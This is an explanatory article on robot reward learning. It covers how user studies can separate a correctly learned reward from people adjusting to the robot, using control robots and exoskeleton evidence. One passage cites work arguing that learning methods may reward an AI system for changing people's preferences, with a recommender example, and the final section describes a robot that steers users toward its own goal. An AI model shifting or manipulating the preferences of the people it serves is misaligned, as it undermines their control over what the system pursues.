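# Study designs that separate correct reward learning from human accommodation to the robot

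## What a high rating of a learned robot can mean

Reward learning methods infer what a person wants from what the person does. The person demonstrates a task, corrects the robot or chooses between behaviors, and an algorithm uses this evidence to infer a reward, which assigns numerical scores to situations and actions. The robot then looks for the actions that score highest. The inferred reward is correct if it ranks possible robot behaviors as the person would, including in untested situations.

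Researchers often check a learned reward by asking people whether they approve of the robot's behavior. People can give the same high rating whether the algorithm found the correct reward or they adjusted to the robot while teaching it.

### How a robot infers a reward

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a table with an open laptop on it, and its owner grips the arm and guides it across a few times. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a task like this, and its method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behavior that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behavior and infers a reward that would explain it.

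The algorithm describes each path τ of the arm by a handful of features, such as how upright the cup stays, how high the arm travels above the table, and how far it keeps from the laptop and from people. Each feature φᵢ has a weight θᵢ, and the reward of a path is the weighted sum:

R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θₖφₖ(τ)

A large weight on distance from the laptop means that a path earns much by staying clear of it. Because people are inconsistent, the algorithm also needs a model of how a reward leads to demonstrations. A common one makes better paths exponentially more likely:

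P(τ) ∝ exp(β · R(τ))

Here β measures how reliably the person acts on the reward. When β is zero, the demonstrations are random, and when it is very high, nearly all of them are the best possible. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the owner's demonstrations most probable, and the robot plans new paths with those weights.

Suppose the owner concentrates on keeping the cup level, and the arm passes the laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. The owner may not care about the laptop, or may care a good deal but have had no attention to spare for it. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own βᵢ, so a feature influences the demonstrations only through the product βᵢθᵢ. That product is near zero whether the owner is indifferent (θᵢ near zero) or inattentive (βᵢ near zero), so the demonstrations alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

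### Ratings in place of a right answer

Some experiments use an assigned reward, a goal the experimenter gives participants in order to know the right answer. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections to make a robot arm's motion match a preference the researchers had fixed beforehand, such as avoiding electronics when carrying coffee. *CRED* (2026), a study of robots that learn from people's choices between paths, defined a true reward in its task instructions and measured how well the inferred reward correlated with it.

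The owner of the coffee arm has no such answer key. The wishes are the owner's own, and few people could state theirs as a list of weights. Researchers who lack an answer key ask for endorsement, meaning the person's stated approval of the robot's behavior. The person can give it by rating the behavior, choosing between behaviors, or saying they are willing to keep using the robot.

People may not prefer the teaching method that yields the most accurate reward, even when the correct reward is known. Merker and colleagues told twelve people which four objectives mattered and had them teach a real arm in three ways. The robot asked for demonstrations without comment, performed its current best path first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Only naming the feature improved the inferred reward on average, by 0.021 on a normalized scale. The reward got slightly worse with no comment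 (−0.018) and after the performance (−0.016). Five people preferred the naming, five preferred the performance and two preferred no comment. They were judging ways of teaching rather than a finished robot, and there were only twelve of them, so the result suggests caution about ratings but doesn't reliably measure how far they diverge from accuracy.

### Two causes, one rating

Y(r, h) is the rating a person would give a robot with reward r after exposure h, the time the person has spent working with, teaching or watching that robot before judging it. The rating rises both when r is correct and when the person accommodates to the robot during h.

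A simple study takes one rating at the start, Y(r₀, h₀), and another after a week of teaching, Y(r₁, h₁). Both the reward and the exposure have changed by then, and the rise splits into two parts:

Y(r₁, h₁) − Y(r₀, h₀) = [Y(r₁, h₁) − Y(r₀, h₁)] + [Y(r₀, h₁) − Y(r₀, h₀)]

The first bracket is the new reward's effect on the owner's rating after the week of exposure. The second is the effect of that week on the rating when the robot has learned nothing. Both contain Y(r₀, h₁), the rating the experienced owner would give the old reward, which the study never collects.

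Suppose an owner's rating rises from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale after a week with the robot and a change to a new reward. Explaining the gain requires a missing value, the rating the owner would give the old reward after that same week. If it is 4, the new reward accounts for the whole gain. If it is 6, the week with the robot does. If it is 7, the owner likes the new reward less than the old one, and growing familiarity has hidden the decline. More participants would make the two observed ratings more precise but would not supply the missing one.

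The rise can also be split using Y(r₁, h₀), the rating a newcomer would give the new reward, and the two splits may give different results. An experienced user may get more out of a good reward than a beginner does, so the amount of the rise that came from the reward may depend on which of them is rating the robot.

### Four kinds of accommodation

Accommodation is any change in the person that comes from dealing with the robot and raises endorsement without the inferred reward being more correct. It takes at least four forms, called here skill, changed teaching, shifted standards and unearned credit. A control for one may not address the others.

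A robot can get a high rating because its user has become more skilled at working with it, which is the plainest form of accommodation. The owner of the coffee arm learns where to set the cup down, when to lean back and when to nudge the arm. Fewer cups spill, although the reward weights haven't changed since the first day. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this. In the study, 60 people supervised an arm through 64 pick-and-place trials. They were told that it was learning from their corrections, but it followed predetermined paths. People missed fewer necessary corrections in the later half of the session than in the early half, so supervision improved while the robot's program stayed the same. The study measured corrections, not ratings, and some of the improvement could come from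 people becoming stricter rather than more able.

Changed teaching means that the person demonstrates differently because of how the robot behaves. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014), 59 adults taught everyday actions to a humanoid robot. The robot's gaze followed the action, wandered at random or stayed still, and how it copied each action was set in advance. Both its gaze and its copying affected how people moved when they demonstrated. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on robot teaching. In several of the studies it covers, teachers modified their demonstrations, exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing even though the robot learned nothing.

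When the robot does learn, the person and the robot change at the same time, each in response to the other. Researchers call this co-adaptation, though Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) note in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* that authors sometimes use the term interchangeably with "co-learning".

Changed teaching differs from the other kinds because it also changes the data the algorithm learns from, which can make the inferred reward better or worse. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to sort screws by pointing at a short one. One teacher points at any short screw, while another picks the longest screw that still counts as short to show the robot where the boundary lies. In simulation, a robot that assumed a single strategy for everyone made more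 sorting errors than one that estimated each teacher's strategy. Losey and O'Malley assumed that a person's strategy stays constant whatever the robot does, but the experiment by Vollmer and colleagues gives reason to doubt that.

The coffee study shows the effect on a real arm. After the robot named a feature it was uncertain about, people attended to that feature and let the others vary more. The inferred reward improved by 0.021 when the algorithm accounted for this shift in attention, but got worse by 0.017 when it treated the same demonstrations as ordinary ones. So a rise in ratings that comes from more informative teaching can reflect a real gain in r. The rise is accommodation only if the reward is no more correct than before. For example, an owner might learn to demonstrate only on a clear table, be pleased with how well the arm copies those paths, and never find out that the weight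 on the laptop is wrong.

Shifted standards are changes in what a person asks of the robot or in what the person wants. Wang and colleagues compared an arm that would have succeeded unaided in 25% of trials with one that would have succeeded in 75%. People supervising the poor arm let about 11% of its failures pass uncorrected, against 3% for the good arm. Unnecessary corrections were more common with the good arm, at about 10% against 2%. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to high expectations and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Some learning methods count the absence of a correction as approval, so this leniency enters their training data. The study compared different groups of people, so it shows that standards depend on the robot but doesn't track how one person's standards change over time. When they do change, the same score means something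 different later, which is called a response shift.

A high rating can also mean that the owner's wishes have changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a formal argument that a method which assumes fixed preferences may reward an AI system for changing them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that such influence may be intentional or a byproduct of optimization, and gives the example of a recommender system whose short, stimulating clips reduce users' appetite for longer material. Both arguments are theoretical, and neither paper includes measurements of a household robot. A household equivalent would be an owner who, after a month of near misses, no longer minds the robot carrying coffee over the keyboard. The inferred reward would then match the owner's wishes because the wishes changed. This raises the question of whose judgment should count,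 which is discussed under naive and experienced evaluators.

Unearned credit is approval that a person gives a robot for something other than its behavior, such as the effort the person put into it. *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (2023) cites an experiment by Sun and Sundar in which people who set up a robot themselves tended to rate the robot and the interaction more highly, partly because they felt a sense of ownership and accomplishment. An owner who has spent a week guiding a robot arm has put in much more effort than those participants did.

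Politeness is another source of high ratings. In *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore. In one experiment, they played the same video on two identical phones and said that one phone ran the interviewer's new player. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's version, and about five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner working through a translator. With the foreign interviewer, people preferred the interviewer's version even when its video was visibly degraded. Psychologists use the term “demand characteristics” for cues about the result a researcher hopes for, and a researcher who stands beside a robot and asks whether it has improved gives many such cues.

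A high rating can also reflect the rater's belief that the robot learns. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI system was adapting word puzzles to them when nothing was adapting. Across two online experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, the description raised expectations, and in the second it also raised people's ratings of their own performance. Neither experiment found a significant effect on error rates. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of functionally identical devices and programs, and up to 77% preferred the one labeled "new". Performance also improved slightly, with 9.7% fewer misses on the "new" mouse, so belief can affect performance as well as opinion. These findings come from screens,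 mice and keyboards and apply to robots only by analogy. But people easily come to believe that a robot is learning. Dallas and colleagues describe scripted robots whose gaze and responsiveness were enough to make teachers think the robots were learning.

### Why approval never singles out one reward

Even if an owner's skill, teaching, standards and goodwill stayed the same all week, a high rating would not identify the reward, because people rate behavior and different rewards can produce the same behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons for this. A reward that scores everything equally makes every behavior optimal, including whatever the owner demonstrated. Rescaling a reward does not change any decision. And two substantively different rewards can both make the observed behavior optimal.

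That last possibility is the most troublesome in a kitchen. Suppose the laptop stood at the left end of the table throughout the teaching. A reward r for avoiding the laptop and a reward r′ for keeping to the right can then produce identical paths. An owner who sees only those paths has no reason to rate the two rewards differently, so Y(r, h) = Y(r′, h) at every level of exposure. The difference becomes visible when someone moves the laptop to the right.

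More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that watching a person in a single task cannot identify the reward, since infinitely many rewards yield the same behavior there. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behavior. It also proves that, under a particular model of noisy choice, demonstrations of one reward in sufficiently different environments determine that reward up to a constant.

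How much the ambiguity matters depends on where the robot will work. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under the standard models of human behavior, the ambiguity is harmless while the robot stays in the environment where it learned, but safe transfer to a new environment is not guaranteed. The paper also shows that some mild errors in the algorithm's assumptions, such as how heavily the person discounts the future, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Even a perfectly controlled rating therefore supports a claim about the behavior the person saw, while a claim about the reward also needs tests in new situations.

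A high rating can reflect the robot's skill, a change in how the person teaches, a shift in the person's standards, or credit the robot did not earn. Every study design can be judged by which of these explanations it rules out and which it leaves possible.

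## How studies ask people to judge a learned reward

A user study of a reward learning method usually compares it with one or more alternatives. Each participant teaches a robot with every method, watches what the robot does with each inferred reward, and fills in a questionnaire. Participants judge the competing rewards in a single session instead of a week apart, which avoids one weakness of the before-and-after study. The ratings can still differ for reasons other than the rewards, depending on how people taught the robot and which questions they answered.

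### Rating robots after teaching them

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) tested DemPref in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. DemPref makes a rough estimate of the reward from a demonstration, then refines it by asking the person to choose between paths. Fifteen people trained a real robot arm with both DemPref and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. They were told to get the arm as close as possible to a target while avoiding a block and staying low.

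For inverse reinforcement learning, each person gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions about which path they preferred. The researchers chose these amounts because the two methods reached similar accuracy with a simulated teacher. They varied which system people used first, since practice at steering could favor whichever came second. This does not rule out every kind of carryover.

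The arm then performed three paths for each inferred reward. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how well the robot accomplished the task, whether it "did what I wanted", how easy the system was to train with, and whether they would use it again. Finally, they chose which robot did the task better and which system they would use for a similar task. Participants favored DemPref on both (p = 0.0201 each). They did not rate it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

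The arm moved on its own while participants watched, so their skill at handling it could not improve the performance they were rating. Their feelings about the training could still affect the score. The questionnaire asked how easy each system was to use, so people knew which one had produced which robot, and many had struggled with the keyboard steering that inverse reinforcement learning relied on. DemPref's questions also showed people many possible paths before they judged the result, so the study compares Y(r₁, h₁) with Y(r₂, h₂), where both the reward and the exposure vary. Irritation with the keyboard is unlikely to explain the whole preference for DemPref, because in many cases the robot trained by inverse reinforcement learning did not try to reach the target.

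Researchers can reduce the influence of such feelings by hiding which method is in use. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a study of how a robot can tell when it has seen enough demonstrations. Eleven people taught a simulated agent in six rounds, one for each combination of three stopping rules and two tasks (crossing a grid and driving along a road). After each round, they saw the learned policy, meaning what the agent would do in each situation, and answered this question on a scale from 1 to 5: "how well did the agent's learned policy match your intended policy or reward function?"

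The researchers' own stopping rule averaged 4.31 on the grid and 4.15 on the road, while the other two averaged between 3.00 and 4.00. These differences were not statistically significant. The number of demonstrations did differ significantly. On the grid, for example, people had to demonstrate 22% of the possible situations under the researchers' rule, against 45% and 64% under the others. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the lack of a standardized rating scale may have hidden a difference in approval. The question also covers both the policy, which participants can see on a screen, and the reward behind it, which they can only guess at.

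### Measuring error as well as approval

Some studies also measure how much the robot's behavior falls short of the goal. The usual measure is regret, the reward lost by following the robot's path instead of the best one:

Regret = R\*(τ\*) − R\*(τ̂)

Here R\* is the true reward, τ\* is the best path under that reward, and τ̂ is the path the robot chose using its inferred reward. Zero regret means the robot did as well as possible in that situation.

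*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) measured regret and collected ratings. Fifteen people were split into three groups of five, and each group taught a real robot arm one task: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. Everyone used four learning methods in varying order and gave each method six pieces of input. For the new method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two choices between paths.

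The new method had the lowest average regret on every task, and participants rated it a significantly better learner than all three alternatives. When asked which method they would use in future, they significantly preferred it to two of the alternatives, but not to behavior cloning (p = 0.353), which copies demonstrations without inferring a reward.

Mehta and Losey note that the time each method took could explain this pattern. Their method and behavior cloning took about 10 minutes, while the other two took more than 15. Participants significantly preferred the new method only over the two slower ones, as one would expect if they simply disliked waiting. Waiting does not explain why they rated the new method a better learner than behavior cloning, which was just as quick. That rating may reflect more accurate learning or smoother movement, since the alternatives produced noisy and inconsistent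 motions.

In *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020), an earlier study from the same laboratory, ten people gave three to five joystick demonstrations of each of three tasks. The researchers ran three algorithms on the same demonstrations, so differences in teaching could not explain why people rated one robot above another.

The tasks were deliberately hard to demonstrate. In one, people had to carry coffee upright, but moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. Two of the algorithms assumed that a person might be unable to show the ideal path. The new one compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler paths. Those paths spilled more coffee, so it inferred that the person wanted the cup upright. Its reward weights were closer to the true ones, its regret was lower, and people rated it significantly higher than the other two (p < 0.01). People gave these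 high ratings to behavior they had been unable to demonstrate, so they were not just responding to seeing their own movements copied.

### Giving people a goal to teach

Researchers can calculate regret only if they know the true reward, so they often assign one. On the tabletop task in *CRED*, the median correlation between the inferred and assigned rewards was 0.97 for the new method and 0.75 and 0.51 for two alternatives. Assigning a reward also works in online studies. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) analyzed 101 people recruited online, many more than the 10 to 15 in the studies above. It measured how much regret fell during each participant's rounds of teaching, to separate that person's contribution from what the robot already knew.

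Verbal instructions can leave part of the reward unspecified. Before each teaching method, Merker and colleagues repeated their four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics, and stay away from people. To measure how much of the assigned reward each person's corrective demonstrations recovered, they added that person's three new demonstrations to a fixed set of earlier ones and inferred a reward from the combined set. They then used the assigned reward, which weighted all four objectives equally, to score the paths chosen under the inferred reward.

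When the robot said it was uncertain about the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others kept the arm as far away as they could. The scoring treated more distance as better, so a participant who thought a moderate distance was enough could follow the instructions sensibly and still lose points.

The advantage of naming the uncertain feature also depended on the algorithm, which gave that feature extra weight only when the robot had named it. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three ways of asking, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Assigning people a reward lets a study check the learned reward against a known answer, but the score still depends on how the algorithm interprets what people do.

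Researchers can make the goal clearer by showing it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* tested FLEX, a method that changes the features in a robot's reward when a person types a correction. Twelve people taught simulated arms to carry coffee, a candle and a bowling ball, using a different method for each. In each of five stages, they saw the robot's current path and a goal path optimized for the true reward, and could replay both as often as they liked.

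After each block of five stages, participants rated the method on seven-point scales. They rated FLEX significantly higher than a method that could only add features on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding of intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). Compared with a method that could only remove features, they rated FLEX significantly higher only on understanding of intent (p = 0.031). One item was whether the robot had done the task "in the way I wanted", although the researchers had chosen how it should be done. Participants also reported what preferences they had been trying to teach, which can reveal whether they understood the assigned goal.

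Showing people a goal path makes the instructions less ambiguous, but it also lets them judge the robot by comparing its path with the one shown by eye. They can rate the match accurately without thinking about which objects the robot should avoid.

### Comparing ratings with known error

When a study assigns the reward, researchers know how wrong each robot is. They can then test how closely endorsement follows correctness by checking whether people give lower ratings to robots with larger errors.

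The FLEX study used a convenient scale for the error:

normalized reward = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

R is the true reward earned by the robot's path, scaled so that the best path scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Suppose people rate three coffee-carrying arms with rewards of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40. If the average ratings are 6.2, 4.8 and 2.5, the ratings follow the true reward fairly well. If they are 6.2, 6.0 and 2.5, people notice the bad arm but can hardly tell the good one from the mediocre one. Then a rating of 6 in a later study would be weak evidence that the learned reward was correct.

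Researchers could then repeat the ratings after people had spent longer with the robots. If the middle arm's rating rose from 4.8 to 5.8 while its behavior stayed the same, the extra point would come from a change in the people. Control robots with a fixed reward are used for the same reason.

Calibrating a reward model requires examples of robots making mistakes, but a real arm can't safely perform every bad path. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) showed people three paths chosen under the true reward, then asked them to compare others in simulation, because a safety filter would have limited a real robot to acceptable behavior. According to the paper, reward models calibrated on such limited data give too much reward to behavior that people reject. Ratings have a similar problem, because a study that shows people only good robots can't test whether they would notice a bad one.

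None of the studies that collected both kinds of data reports this comparison for individual participants. Mehta and Losey, Jonnavittula and Losey, and the FLEX study give errors and ratings for each method, and in all three the new method had the lowest errors and the highest ratings. This is weak evidence of a link. With three methods, the most accurate one would get the highest rating a third of the time even if ratings were unrelated to accuracy. Methods also differ in speed and smoothness, which can affect ratings by themselves.

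A better test would check, within each method, whether people whose robots had less regret also gave higher ratings. Trinh and colleagues had the data for this, since each round had a reward written in numbers, a learned policy and a rating, but they report only average ratings. The published FLEX results are less suitable because the rewards the researchers scored were not exactly the ones participants had rated. In a separate analysis after the study, the researchers combined people's typed corrections with expert demonstrations and scored the rewards learned from both.

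The averages in *CRED* hide large differences between participants. For its least accurate method, the middle half of participants had correlations spanning 0.88, so some people ended up with a much better reward than others. Those people's ratings of the learned robot would have made a good calibration test, but the questionnaire covered the teaching instead, with questions about workload and how easy it was to choose between paths.

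### Judging someone else's goal

People teaching an assigned reward are judging a goal that isn't their own. The laptop on the table belongs to the laboratory, and they won't have to live with the robot. Their ratings may track correctness more closely than an owner's would, because they can check the robot's behavior against fixed instructions, while an owner's standards may change over weeks of use. But an owner's ratings could also be more accurate, because someone whose own laptop is at risk may notice a near miss that a participant ignores. A calibration made with assigned goals can't show which effect is larger.

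In Trinh and colleagues' driving task, participants designed their own reward by giving numerical weights to three lanes, collisions and a patch of dirt. This let people choose the goal while giving the researchers a known reward to check against. About 8% of the driving demonstrations were suboptimal by the participant's own weights, compared with 14% on the grid, where the study supplied the reward. Trinh and colleagues conclude that people do not perfectly follow even a reward they specified themselves. The weights may also not have fully captured what people wanted, in which case the researchers were checking against a slightly wrong reward.

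*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) did not assign participants a goal, on the grounds that the true reward is internal to them. Ten students with driving experience answered two kinds of questions, and the researchers inferred one reward from each kind. In each of 10 test environments, participants then saw the best path according to each reward and chose the one they preferred. This design lets participants judge by their own goals and compares the rewards in several situations, but it shows only which reward is better, and both could still be wrong.

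### Testing in new situations

A robot can follow the right path during training for the wrong reason. Palan and colleagues guarded against this by testing in two scenes that differed from the training scene. In one, the block was closer to the robot than in training. Inverse reinforcement learning had put too much weight on avoiding collisions in several cases, and in that scene the robot stayed away from the target because reaching it meant passing near the block.

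A simplified version shows how two rewards can lead to the same choice in training but different choices in the test. Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points, passing the block subtracts the block's closeness multiplied by a weight, and staying still earns zero. The correct weight is 2, but the algorithm infers 5. The block's closeness is 1 in training and 4 in the test.

| Inferred weight | Reward for reaching the target in training | Reward for reaching the target in the test |
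|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 10 − 2 × 1 = 8 | 10 − 2 × 4 = 2 |
| 5 (too high) | 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 | 10 − 5 × 4 = −10 |

In training, both robots reach for the target, so a person watching has no reason to rate them differently. In the test, the robot with the correct weight still reaches, while the other gets more reward by staying still. The second robot's weight was already wrong in training, but the error could not affect its behavior in that scene.

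The FLEX study built a similar test into its sequence of scenes. At one stage of the coffee task, a phone overlaps with a laptop on the table. The robot has learned only to avoid the laptop, but this also keeps it clear of the phone, so it appears to have learned to avoid both. When the researchers remove the laptop at the next stage, the robot no longer has a reason to avoid the phone, and the person has to correct it.

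Researchers need to consider which wrong rewards could explain the training data, then choose new scenes in which those rewards and the correct one favor different paths. Moving the laptop a few centimeters would not reveal that the learned reward lacks a rule about phones. With an assigned reward, researchers can calculate the regret in each scene, but with a personal reward they have to rely on people's judgments again. Someone who has come to accept near misses with the laptop may also accept them with the phone, so new scenes can expose a wrong reward without correcting for a lenient judge.

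## Control robots whose reward never changes

Judges can grow lenient as they spend time with a robot, so researchers need to measure how much of a rating comes from that time. They can use a fixed-reward robot, a control whose reward they set in advance and do not change during the study. Any rise in its ratings must have a cause other than the robot's learning.

The before-and-after study doesn't measure Y(r₀, h₁), the rating an experienced owner would give the old reward. A fixed-reward robot provides this value. Researchers can give some people a robot that keeps the old reward, r₀, all week and compare them with people whose robot learned. They can also let every robot learn and then bring back the old reward for a final test, much as a study of the gaze-typing system X2T did with a non-adaptive interface.

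With separate groups, the calculation is a subtraction:

Effect of learning = (rise with the learning robot) − (rise with the fixed robot)

Suppose ratings of the learning robot go from 4 to 6 in a week, and ratings of the fixed robot go from 4 to 5.2. Changes in the people then account for 1.2 points of the rise and the new reward for 0.8. This assumes that people adjust equally to both robots, that the tasks don't get easier, and that the fixed robot responds to the same situation in the same way all week.

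### Choosing what the fixed robot does

The choice of reward for a control robot affects what the comparison measures. One option is a generic reward shared by all participants, such as the average of the weights inferred from earlier participants. Comparing the learning robot with a control that uses this reward estimates what the robot gained by learning from its own user, but the estimate can include improvements that have little to do with that user. For example, if the generic weights make the coffee arm travel too high for almost everyone, any robot that learns to travel lower will get better ratings.

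Researchers can also let the robot learn from its user for one session and then freeze the reward. This comparison estimates what the later teaching added. A small difference could mean that the first session taught the robot nearly everything it needed, so it would not show that the learning method had failed.

With either of these robots, users' beliefs still differ if they know which robot is learning. A sham-learning robot removes this difference. The researchers tell the user that it is learning, and the user teaches it as usual, but its reward stays the same. Users of the sham robot and the learning robot then put in similar effort and have similar expectations, so unearned credit should raise both robots' ratings.

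| Fixed robot | What the learning robot's advantage over it estimates | What can distort the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reward | The benefit of learning from this user | Improvements that would suit anyone, and the user's belief that one robot learns |
| Reward frozen early | The benefit of later teaching | The user's belief that one robot is still learning |
| Falsely said to be learning | The benefit of the new reward, with belief and effort similar | Users who notice that their teaching has no effect |

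A study could include two control robots with the same generic reward, which never changes. Participants are told that one, the sham, learns from them and that the other is fixed. Suppose every participant's rating starts at 4, and after a week the averages are 6.0 for the learning robot, 5.5 for the sham and 5.0 for the openly fixed robot. Of the learning robot's 2-point rise, 1 point comes from familiarity, 0.5 from teaching a robot that supposedly learns, and 0.5 from the learned reward.

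### Training and customization in exoskeletons

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from exoskeletons, wearable machines that help people move. In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) trained 15 people who had never worn one. Motors pulled on a frame at each ankle in a pattern defined by four numbers: the peak force, when it came in the stride, how long the force took to rise, and how long it took to fall.

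The machine's goal was to reduce the energy people used in walking, which the researchers estimated from the walkers' breathing. It did not infer a reward. An algorithm tried different settings for two minutes each, ranked them by energy use and moved toward the better ones. The setting therefore corresponds to the reward in a robot study, and anything the experiment implies about learned rewards is an analogy.

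On the first day, everyone tried a generic setting, the average of the best settings found for ten people in a pilot experiment. They then had five days of training, with 72 minutes of walking each day before a series of tests. The researchers split them into three groups of five:

- In the continued optimization group, the algorithm resumed each day from the previous day's best setting.
- In the re-optimization group, it started over each day, so people kept encountering widely varying settings.
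- The static group had only the generic setting. A sound marked a supposed change every two minutes, and participants did not know that the settings were all identical.

The static group comes close to a sham-learning control. The continued optimization group also tried the generic setting repeatedly, so the researchers could track people's progress on an unchanged setting while the algorithm customized another for them.

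The energy savings are relative to wearing the exoskeleton with its assistance turned off. The figures after training come from the continued optimization group.

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 10.0% | 30.6% |
| Customized | Not tested | 39.3% |

Poggensee and Collins attribute about half of the final saving to training and a quarter to customization. Their shares follow from moving through the table one step at a time:

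- Generic assistance before training: 10.0 points, or 25% of the final saving
- Training: 30.6 − 10.0 = 20.6 points, or 52%
- Customization: 39.3 − 30.6 = 8.7 points, or 22%

Researchers who compared only beginners on the generic setting with trained users on the customized one would have found a gain of 29.3 points. They could easily have credited the algorithm with all of it, even though people gained 20.6 of those points with a setting that never changed.

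The starting figure of 10.0% is less certain than it appears in the table, because it is the average for all 15 people, while the later figures come from five. Some people in the static group already had large savings on the first day, so the continued optimization group may have started below 10.0%. People also needed about 27 minutes to get used to walking with the assistance off, which may have raised the first-day baseline and made the early savings look larger than they were. Either problem would make the true effect of training larger than 20.6 points.

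### Shares that depend on the order

Novices never tried the final customized settings, which did not exist until the end of training. The empty cell in the table matters because the calculation above adds training first and customization second. Let x be the percentage that novices would have saved with those settings. Adding customization first gives a different split:

Customization = x − 10.0

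Training = 39.3 − x

If x were 18.7%, both orders would give the same shares, because customization would add 8.7 points to the saving for both novices and trained users. If x were 10.0%, customization would add nothing for novices, and training would account for 29.3 points, or 75% of the final saving. If x were 25.0%, customization would account for 15.0 points and training for 14.3.

The value of x was plausibly below 18.7%. The customized settings had a higher average peak torque than the generic one (0.68 newton-meters per kilogram of body weight against 0.54), and Poggensee and Collins note that novices often can't accept strong assistance. Participants at first found even the generic setting too strong. The benefit of customization may therefore have depended on training, in which case the split "half training, a quarter customization" depends on the order in which the table's conditions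 are compared and is not a fixed property of the exoskeleton.

Some of the 8.7 points may not have come from personal fit either. The best timing for the peak was nearly the same for all five people and later than in the generic setting, so a new generic setting based on trained users might have captured part of the gain. Testing each person with a setting learned from someone else would help separate personal fit from general improvement.

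The best setting also changed as people gained experience. The timing of the peak settled after about two rounds of optimization, or 36 minutes, but its strength was still increasing at the end of the study. The researchers' model predicted that the strength would level off after about 1,900 minutes. A setting frozen after the first day would probably have had good timing but too little force for an experienced user. A robot's reward could similarly go out of date if its user's preferences changed with practice.

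### How long to run the control, and what to measure

Poggensee and Collins modeled energy cost as a curve that falls quickly at first and then levels off:

cost(t) = a + a₀e^(−ωt)

Here t is minutes of assisted walking, a is the eventual cost, a₀ is the excess cost at the start, and ω sets how quickly the excess disappears. They counted people as expert once the curve came within 5% of a. By this measure, expertise took 109 minutes across the whole study, far longer than most exoskeleton studies last. In Mehta and Losey's robot-teaching study, the quicker methods took only about 10 minutes each, so participants may still have been improving rapidly when they gave their ratings.

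The training groups also adapted at different speeds. People in the static group took an estimated 218 minutes to become expert with the generic setting, while those in the continued optimization group took 131. By the end, the groups had similar savings with it, 28.2% and 30.6%. A study that stopped after two hours would have measured the static group when it was much further from its final level than the other group was. Subtracting the static group's gain from the other group's would then have removed too little of the human learning and attributed the rest to the algorithm.

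The re-optimization group did worse, saving only 17.5% with the generic setting after training and 11.6% with the customized settings. Poggensee and Collins suggest that people facing so much variation may have settled on a cautious way of walking that worked acceptably with every setting. A learning robot that changes too much may likewise prevent its users from becoming skilled. The subtraction assumes equal accommodation to both robots, which equal time with each does not guarantee.

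With five people per group, some comparisons were weak. The static group's improvement from the first day was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), partly because some of its members had done so well at the start. The continued optimization group provides stronger evidence that people improve with an unchanged setting, since its gain with the generic setting was significant (p = 0.005).

These figures all concern energy, which can fall without anyone liking the device more. The researchers did not measure preferences, but they report that many participants disliked the assistance at first and had a better opinion of it by the end, and that the strength of the generic setting came to feel more comfortable. These reports are consistent with people coming to approve of an unchanged device, but they don't show how much a rating would have risen.

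### When people adopt the robot's goal

A person's behavior can also come to match a robot's fixed reward because the person changes goals. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) had 51 people use a joystick to direct a robot arm as it cleared two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle the arm should take first. The researchers then made the other bottle the robot's preferred goal, to imitate a robot that knows something the person doesn't, such as which bottle is heavier.

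They compared three robots, with different people using each. One followed the person's choice. Another went for its own preferred bottle whatever the person did with the joystick. The third, the mutually adapting robot, tried to lead people to its bottle but gave way to those who seemed unlikely to switch.

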